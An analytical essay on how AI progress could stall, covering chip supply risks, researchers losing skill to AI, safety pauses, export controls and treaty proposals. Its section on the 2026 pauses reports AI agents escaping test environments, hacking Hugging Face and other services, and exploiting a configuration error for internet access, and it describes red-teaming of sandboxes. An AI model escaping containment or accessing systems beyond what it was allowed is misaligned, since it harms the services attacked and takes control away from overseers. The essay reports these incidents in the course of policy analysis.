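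Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about 5% in its first year. The difference is larger for AI, because a war could destroy the factories and kill or scatter the people who know how to run them, while a blockade would leave both in place and shipments could resume when it ended.

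Suppose the world got no new AI chips for three years, after a period in which purchases had grown by 50% a year. At the end, 77% of the chips would still be in service if chips last six years, but only 42% if they last four. The drop would be smaller in practice, because owners would keep old chips for longer and factories in South Korea and the United States would go on making some new ones. It would still be a reversal, because the world would have to rebuild factories before it could make as many advanced chips as before.

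Three years may be optimistic. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. That took more than three years in peacetime, even with help from experienced staff in Taiwan, where TSMC also trained hundreds of American engineers. Intel has long copied successful factories down to the smallest details, because its engineers can't always tell which ones matter. Anyone replacing TSMC after a war might have no working factory to copy.

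Natural disasters look less dangerous. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said it had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. It lost roughly $90 million.

The most advanced chips also depend on a single Dutch company, ASML. It is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers needed until 2019 to use the technology in mass production. It sold 44 of the machines in 2024. If ASML's factory in Veldhoven burned down, chipmakers could keep using the machines they own, but they rely on the company for parts and repairs.

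China has been trying to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine without ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Rebuilding ASML's abilities elsewhere would probably take years too, even with some of its own people.

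In the 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen notes that, by an old rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so fewer companies can afford to build one. He concludes that regulation or an attack affecting a small number of sites could slow progress. The industry has since become even more concentrated. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make them.

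Chip factories are vulnerable, but a shock has to be very large to cause lasting harm. In 2011, floods in Thailand shut factories that made a large share of the world's hard drives. Prices jumped, but production largely recovered within a year because the companies still had their designs, staff and other factories. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would be worse, since there is much less spare capacity elsewhere.

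### If much more than chip making collapsed

A global collapse, such as one caused by nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than Covid, would probably end advanced chip making long before it destroyed the textbooks. Chip factories need constant power, very pure chemicals and thousands of suppliers in many countries. Open-weight models wouldn't help for long, because the hard drives and chips would eventually fail and nobody could replace them.

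People can take centuries to regain a lost ability. The concrete dome of the Pantheon in Rome remained the largest in the world for about 1,300 years. Survivors of a modern collapse would have far more books than medieval builders did, and they would know that advanced chips and AI are possible. But they would still have to rebuild the industries that supply a chip factory before they could build one.

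This possibility matters little for a forecast of the next ten years. At an invented rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of such a collapse would be 1% over a decade and almost 10% over a century. A war over Taiwan is more likely than that and would set chip making back by years.

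## Whether human skill grows or shrinks when AI does the research

People can also lose a skill when a machine takes over the work they used to practise on, even without a war or factory closure. Suppose a research team could finish ten projects a year in 2024 without AI. By 2030 it finishes sixty a year with AI, but could finish only six without it. The team's output has grown sixfold, while its members' ability to do the work without AI has fallen by 40%.

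The second number hardly matters unless a government bans the tools, a supplier withdraws them or someone finds a serious fault in them. The team would then restart from six projects a year. A fault could be the worst of these, because the people who had to repair it would have stopped doing the work. If only one company withdrew its model, a team would lose much less, because it could switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one.

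### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and some of the others came from automatic tools, so people wrote even less than the remaining fifth. Programmers elsewhere relied on AI much less at the start of the year. Fortune (2026) cites a study in Science that put AI's share of Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub at about 29% in the United States.

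A count of lines doesn't show who makes the decisions. In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

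Anthropic used Claude to produce these ratings. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, 26% is too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this possible bias among the problems Anthropic acknowledges.

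OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work.

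In November, METR published a partial outside check based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of progress, not the share of work that Claude does. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's computing power was also growing over this period, so the finding doesn't show that AI research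 could now speed up without more chips or people.

Anthropic's staff feel a much bigger difference. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be exaggerating. In May, METR criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made half of the work twelve times faster and left the other half unchanged, a project would go about 1.85 times as fast. People would then spend 92% of their time on the half that AI hadn't sped up, so they would get more practice at it and very little at the other half.

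### The part that people still do

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

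The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers but dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the money. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

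The authors knew they were reading an AI's work on their own question, which may have made them harsher. Two papers is a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Agents do much better when they can measure their own success. In an Anthropic experiment, two researchers spent a week on a method for having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

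Claude's judgement also looks weaker in the full results of Anthropic's comparison between Claude and its researchers. Claude chose a better next step 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to go off course. When the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

For now, people supply most of the judgement about what to try, which results to trust and when to give up. It is unclear whether they can keep that judgement without doing the rest of the work. If researchers learn to spot a bad experiment by running hundreds of them, handing the experiments to AI will eventually weaken the skill that AI lacks. But if they can learn it by supervising agents, they will get far more practice than before, because they will see the results of many more experiments. No one has tested this on AI researchers,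 but there are experiments on simpler skills.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), studied 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and a random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. They finished the programs only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin did the study at Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to want this result.

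Some of the people who used AI learned more than others. Those who let it write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. Each group had only a handful of people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

A larger experiment did assign people to different kinds of AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school through four mathematics sessions. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems than those with only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower than them in an exam without AI. They did not think they had learned any less. Other pupils used a version that gave hints written with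 teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. They did 127% better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues reported similar harm from much shorter use. In experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, people who had about ten minutes of help from AI then did worse on their own than those who had never had help, and were more likely to give up.

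But practising with AI can also make people better at a task. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool that improved their drafts. Those who practised with the tool put in less effort but wrote better letters afterwards without it. A finished letter shows a writer what to aim for, but pupils who are given the answer to an equation don't learn from it how to solve the next one.

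Experienced programmers are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 developers work on software projects they had known for years, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, but that the developers afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. One of them, Quentin Anthony, compared the AI to a button with a 1% chance of solving everything, which people keep pressing because it is more fun than the alternative.

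METR reported on a follow-up trial with newer tools in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had withheld tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. Both trials measured speed, so they don't show whether anyone's skill had declined, but the second does show how quickly experienced developers can become unwilling to work without AI.

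### Doctors, pilots and Go players

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

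Critics point out that the clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Patients were also not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed. And three months is a short time for doctors with that much experience to lose their skill. The drop is worrying, but loss of skill is only one of several possible causes.

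Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched systems off. The pilots could still steer by hand and read their instruments fairly well. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Years of supervising the autopilot had not preserved these skills, which are the ones closest to a researcher's judgement.

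Professional Go players have improved since AI surpassed them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose noticeably after the program AlphaGo beat the world-class player Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

The evidence from Go is encouraging, and it is rare in covering a whole profession over several years. But Go players have to compete without AI, so they study its moves to play better themselves. An AI researcher can use AI every day and has no such reason to keep up the old skills. The effect on people's own ability may depend less on how good the AI is than on whether they still have to do some of their work without it.

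### Where the next experts would come from

People become senior researchers by first being junior ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it, such as programming, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

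Remote work could explain some of this. Most exposed jobs can be done from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that young programmers at a large company got more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates. An employer whose staff work from home might therefore prefer to hire people who need less teaching. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same pattern when they left out jobs that can be done remotely, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may also have played a part.

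A shortage of beginners takes a long time to become a shortage of experts. Suppose a field has 10,000 experts who each work for 30 years, so that about 333 retire each year and as many newcomers replace them. If the number of newcomers halves, the field still has about 8,300 experts ten years later. The leading AI developers have been hiring quickly, so there is no sign yet that AI research itself is short of young people.

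But the newcomers may learn less from their colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as good news, since researchers now get immediate help from agents. But people also pick up tacit knowledge by talking to colleagues. An Anthropic employee described each request that goes to Claude instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

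People outside the leading companies also have less to learn from. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months. A Stanford-led team scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The team changed both the questions and the list of companies between those years, and those changes may explain part of the drop.

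Before METR published its report, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might have helped other developers go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety concern, but the more know-how stays inside a few companies, the more the world would lose if one of them broke up. Chinese developers have partly made up for this secrecy, and DeepSeek in particular has described its training methods in detail.

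### AI as teacher and archive

AI could also spread expertise faster than companies hide it. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor they designed around proven teaching methods. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. A good tutor for AI research could reach people with no experts nearby, in countries that have done little AI research so far. This is one of the few ways the supply of researchers could grow quickly.

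Agents also leave records. Raj reports that about 30,000 of them were working at Anthropic at any given time in August, and that the company's monitoring systems cover all of their actions. The makers of Fogbank, the warhead material, left far fewer records. Someone trying to reconstruct a training run from 2026 could have an AI search every command the agents ran. It would be hard to know what mattered, since Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August alone.

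The strongest reason for optimism is that AI models now have much of the practical skill, such as fixing a failing training run, and saved copies of them don't decay. These copies protect capacity well against retirements, bankruptcies and forgetting, but not against a ban on using such models, and only a little against a hidden fault that they all share.

### From half an hour to ten years

The experiments mostly tested people within minutes or days, on skills that take hours to learn. Anthropic reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which would add up to about 10,000 hours over ten years. The harm to their skills could grow far larger than any trial has found, or people could learn within a few months to use AI without losing much skill. We can't determine which is more likely from a gap in quiz scores after half an hour.

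A field can also retain a skill if only some of its members keep it. Decades ago, most programmers stopped writing assembly language, the instructions closest to what a processor runs, but a few specialists still write it, and that has been enough. If nine in ten AI researchers could no longer train a model unaided, average skill would be very low, but the remaining tenth could teach the others after a ban. This would work only if those people were in the right places and someone paid them to stay in practice.

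None of these experiments measured how quickly people regain a skill, which matters most for recovery. Adults usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Losing AI tools would be a nuisance if a laboratory's staff needed three months to work well without them, but a serious reversal if they needed three years. Lockheed's loss of about 4% of its experience a month came from a production line that had slowed down, so it is a poor guide to how fast researchers would lose skill while still reading code and debating results every day.

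A laboratory could find out whether its researchers' skills are growing or shrinking by having a few teams do one project a year without AI and comparing the results over time, as airlines check that their pilots can still fly by hand. METR had trouble finding developers who would give up AI for even some of their tasks, which suggests that such tests will get harder to run the longer laboratories wait.

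## Pauses, bans and export controls

Companies and governments can also slow or stop AI development on purpose. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training over safety concerns, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. These measures have held back particular companies or countries while the world's capacity to build AI kept growing. Some campaigners want a much longer halt, which could have a larger effect.

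### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then found that its own models had got into real computer systems during tests. Both companies stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a good score on practice tasks.

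The dates below come mainly from the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | about a month | testing and repair of existing tasks |
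| OpenAI, summer | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, August | reinforcement learning on riskier tasks | several weeks, and longer for some tasks | work on automatic monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | training of its most capable models | until 1 October | tests of new defences |
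| Anthropic, November | pre-training of its next model | at least six weeks, until January | smaller-scale research |

OpenAI paused training in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found before resuming training. By early December only Anthropic's pre-training delay was still holding up a leading model.

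Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that delay on 30 November. He said it would give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on the values its developers intend. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work, after moving dozens earlier. They keep their skills, and Anthropic could move them back.

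Customers saw less of a pause, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, as the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue but still has the model.

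Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date. One commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have been spending its compute on other stages of training at this point in its usual cycle anyway. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though Anthropic is the only source for its exact length.

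Some of the burden will remain after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If all of a company's work were monitored this way, 100 units of compute would do the work that 83 did before. Compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the company would make up that loss in about two months.

### Why no measure registered the pauses

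At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-week stop in all progress would leave the Epoch Capabilities Index half a point lower than it would otherwise be, and a six-week stop would leave it 1.6 points lower. Routine revisions to the index can be larger than that. METR's time horizons wouldn't show such a short stop either, because its tasks have become too easy. The pauses left every chip in place, so hardware counts don't show them.

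The true effect was probably smaller than those figures because research continued. If researchers triple algorithmic efficiency each year, six weeks of their work makes a training run about 14% more efficient. A run that starts six weeks late with better methods is therefore less than six weeks behind.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions, and the group wants a far longer pause.

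He expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments. Each time the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Unlike a one-off delay, this wait recurs with each such model. Lifland estimates that if leading developers kept to 14 days, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the takeover of AI research by about two months and that of office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

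Amodei calls a six-week pause very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about Anthropic's position, since a rival could use those weeks to catch up. The pause matters less for humanity as a whole, because other companies with nearly the same capabilities kept training.

### Chips that China couldn't buy

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was nearly as powerful but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government banned that too a year after the first ban, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December said it would allow the stronger H200. So China has faced a changing and incomplete restriction on chips, but it has had plenty of the other inputs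 to AI, including engineers, electricity and money.

Chinese companies found several ways to cope:

- They used chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves a lot of computing. American developers use similar methods, so DeepSeek might have done this without the controls.
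- They bought Chinese chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.
- They bought smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.
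- They rented Nvidia chips in other countries, until the United States tightened its rules on this in November 2026.

Together these fell far short of replacing normal imports. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data set of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The data set covers only a fraction of the world's machines.

The gap in model capabilities was much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points on its index. Its estimated lag for open-weight models, about three months in late 2025, also covers American models such as Meta's. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is an executive's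 estimate, but it is compatible with Epoch AI's figure.

A steady lag means Chinese models have been improving at about the same rate as American ones, from a lower level. If the export controls caused the whole lag, they set Chinese models back by about seven months. They probably caused only part of it, since Chinese language models were already behind in 2022.

But Chinese developers could follow American ones by reading their papers, hiring people with American experience and training their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Another commenter under the same LessWrong post suspects that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. The late models at Z.ai and Moonshot AI in November are consistent with a growing lag, though the new limits on renting chips are a simpler explanation. If every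 country had lost the same share of its chips, there would have been no leader to copy, and progress would probably have slowed more.

The controls also did little to reduce the world's total supply of AI chips. Nvidia could sell nearly all the chips it could get made, so most of the ones China didn't receive went to buyers elsewhere. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could add to humanity's capacity in the long run.

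### Data centres, local opposition and the 2026 elections

Local opponents can block a single data centre more easily than they can stop AI development. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a project that would have needed the city's water. The developer changed the cooling system and continued the project outside the city limits. Data Center Watch counted roughly $200 billion of projects as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. Because projects can continue after being blocked, that total overstates how much construction was lost worldwide.

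A shortage of grid connections affects many sites at once. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, and an earlier pause in Ireland suggests that data centres' electricity use can keep growing for years after such a pause begins. From early 2022 the Irish grid operator stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin. Electricity use by data centres across Ireland grew by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. It kept growing because sites with earlier contracts were still filling up. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the pause with rules that require new data centres to provide their own generation or storage.

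Data centre growth in Ireland slowed over three years but did not stall. Companies that couldn't build in Dublin could still build elsewhere in Europe. In Texas, some developers are already installing gas turbines on their sites, which makes them less dependent on the grid but raises costs.

National limits would be harder to avoid. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a US-wide moratorium on new AI data centres. According to Johnson, voters' anger about AI and data centres helped shape the November 2026 elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. By early December, the elections had affected investors' expectations more than construction.

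### Proposals for a longer slowdown or a halt

In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

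*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Amodei wants a law that includes the waiting period and lets the government block training or release when a model's safeguards don't match its abilities. To restrain China, he supports three bills on chips and exports, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

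Under these proposals, capacity would still grow, but more slowly. Companies could keep buying chips and hiring researchers, and a developer with good safeguards might barely slow down. Lifland prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development. This cap would slow the development of new methods while the number of chips serving customers kept rising.

Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep its lead.

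The most detailed plan for such a deal comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It has three main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors watch runs above 10²².
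- Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must move them to registered sites, where inspectors can check what they are doing.
- Nobody may do research that brings such powerful AI closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the first limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would not be enough without the ban on research, because a training run at the limit would match Grok 4 within six years if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year.

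The treaty would let people go on using existing models, so most of the chips could keep running. But it would reduce the capacity to build advanced AI. Training at 2025 levels would immediately become illegal, and after ten or twenty years few people would have recent practice at it. The knowledge wouldn't disappear, partly because copies of open-weight models would survive, but anyone who wanted to resume would have to rebuild teams and relearn the skills. MIRI's team accepts that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

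### Would a pause only store up a jump?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The researcher Nora Belrose and others objected that a pause would create an *overhang*. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, developers would use the accumulated chips and ideas, and AI would jump to about where it would have been anyway. People would have lost the chance to learn from the models in between, which could make the jump more dangerous than steady progress.

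This holds only if the inputs keep growing at their old pace. Chips cost money, which comes from customers who want better models and from investors who expect them. Many new methods come from large experiments, which a pause would stop. Suppose the largest training run has been growing fivefold a year, a pause lasts two years, and the old rate of growth returns afterwards. The lasting delay depends on how quickly compute builds up in the meantime:

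| Growth in compute for the next run, during the pause | First run after the pause, compared with the last one before it | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 25 times as large | none |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 times | 10 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.3 times | 18 months |
| none | the same size | 2 years |

For a short pause, the overhang argument is nearly right. Buyers have already ordered their chips, and few investors would leave over six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. But in a pause of several years, companies would have little reason to order chips they weren't allowed to use for training. They would still buy some to serve customers, so AI capabilities would probably jump when the pause ended, but by less than the argument predicts.

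Governments could also spread out the jump by raising a limit on training in steps. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no good example. This is only mild evidence against large jumps, because few technologies have gone through a long pause while their inputs kept accumulating.

### What happened to paused virus research

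In October 2014 the American government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory. The pause covered 21 projects, but officials later let ten continue. Other research on the same viruses went on throughout.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals. In the best-known experiments, Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They got approval to resume that kind of work only around the start of 2019. The panel had reviewed just three proposals by 2022.

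The official three-year pause therefore lasted more than four years in practice, and no rush of postponed experiments followed. Both scientists kept the ability to do the experiments because they kept their laboratories going with related work. AI researchers might find that harder under a treaty that also banned the related work. But the case is a poor guide to how quickly AI developers would start again, because virologists in 2017 had no large stock of idle equipment waiting for them and few companies stood to earn money from the results.

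## How forecasts of AI allow for a stall

The same forecast date for advanced AI can mean different things, because forecasters treat pauses, crashes and wars differently. Some extend a past trend and assume that nothing interrupts it. Others model the inputs to AI and let them grow more slowly in later years. Experts who answer surveys usually give a single date, and each must decide how much to allow for a stall. Some forecasts apply only if nothing serious disrupts progress.

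### What the dates leave out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, gives an example of plain extrapolation. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, which would have to double about eight times to reach a month of work. At one doubling every 218 days, that takes 4.8 years, until autumn 2029. The researchers call this calculation naive. It leaves out limits on compute, which they expect to slow the trend somewhat, and AI's help with research, which they expect to speed it up.

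The AI Futures Project includes both in its model. For most of 2026, its main milestone was the *automated coder*, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

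Readers couldn't tell whether these dates allowed for a stall. The group's supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they didn't. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) settled this in August with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts exclude slowdowns caused by government intervention, the only example they give, and presumably those caused by a collapse in funding.

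In the AI Futures Project's model, compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future. The project told a reader that this is partly why the model's later dates are spread out. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Brendan Halstead distrusts its confidence and lowered these to 60% and 80%, according to the project. He therefore leaves a 20% chance that an automated coder won't have arrived by January 2035, even if no government or financial crisis interferes.

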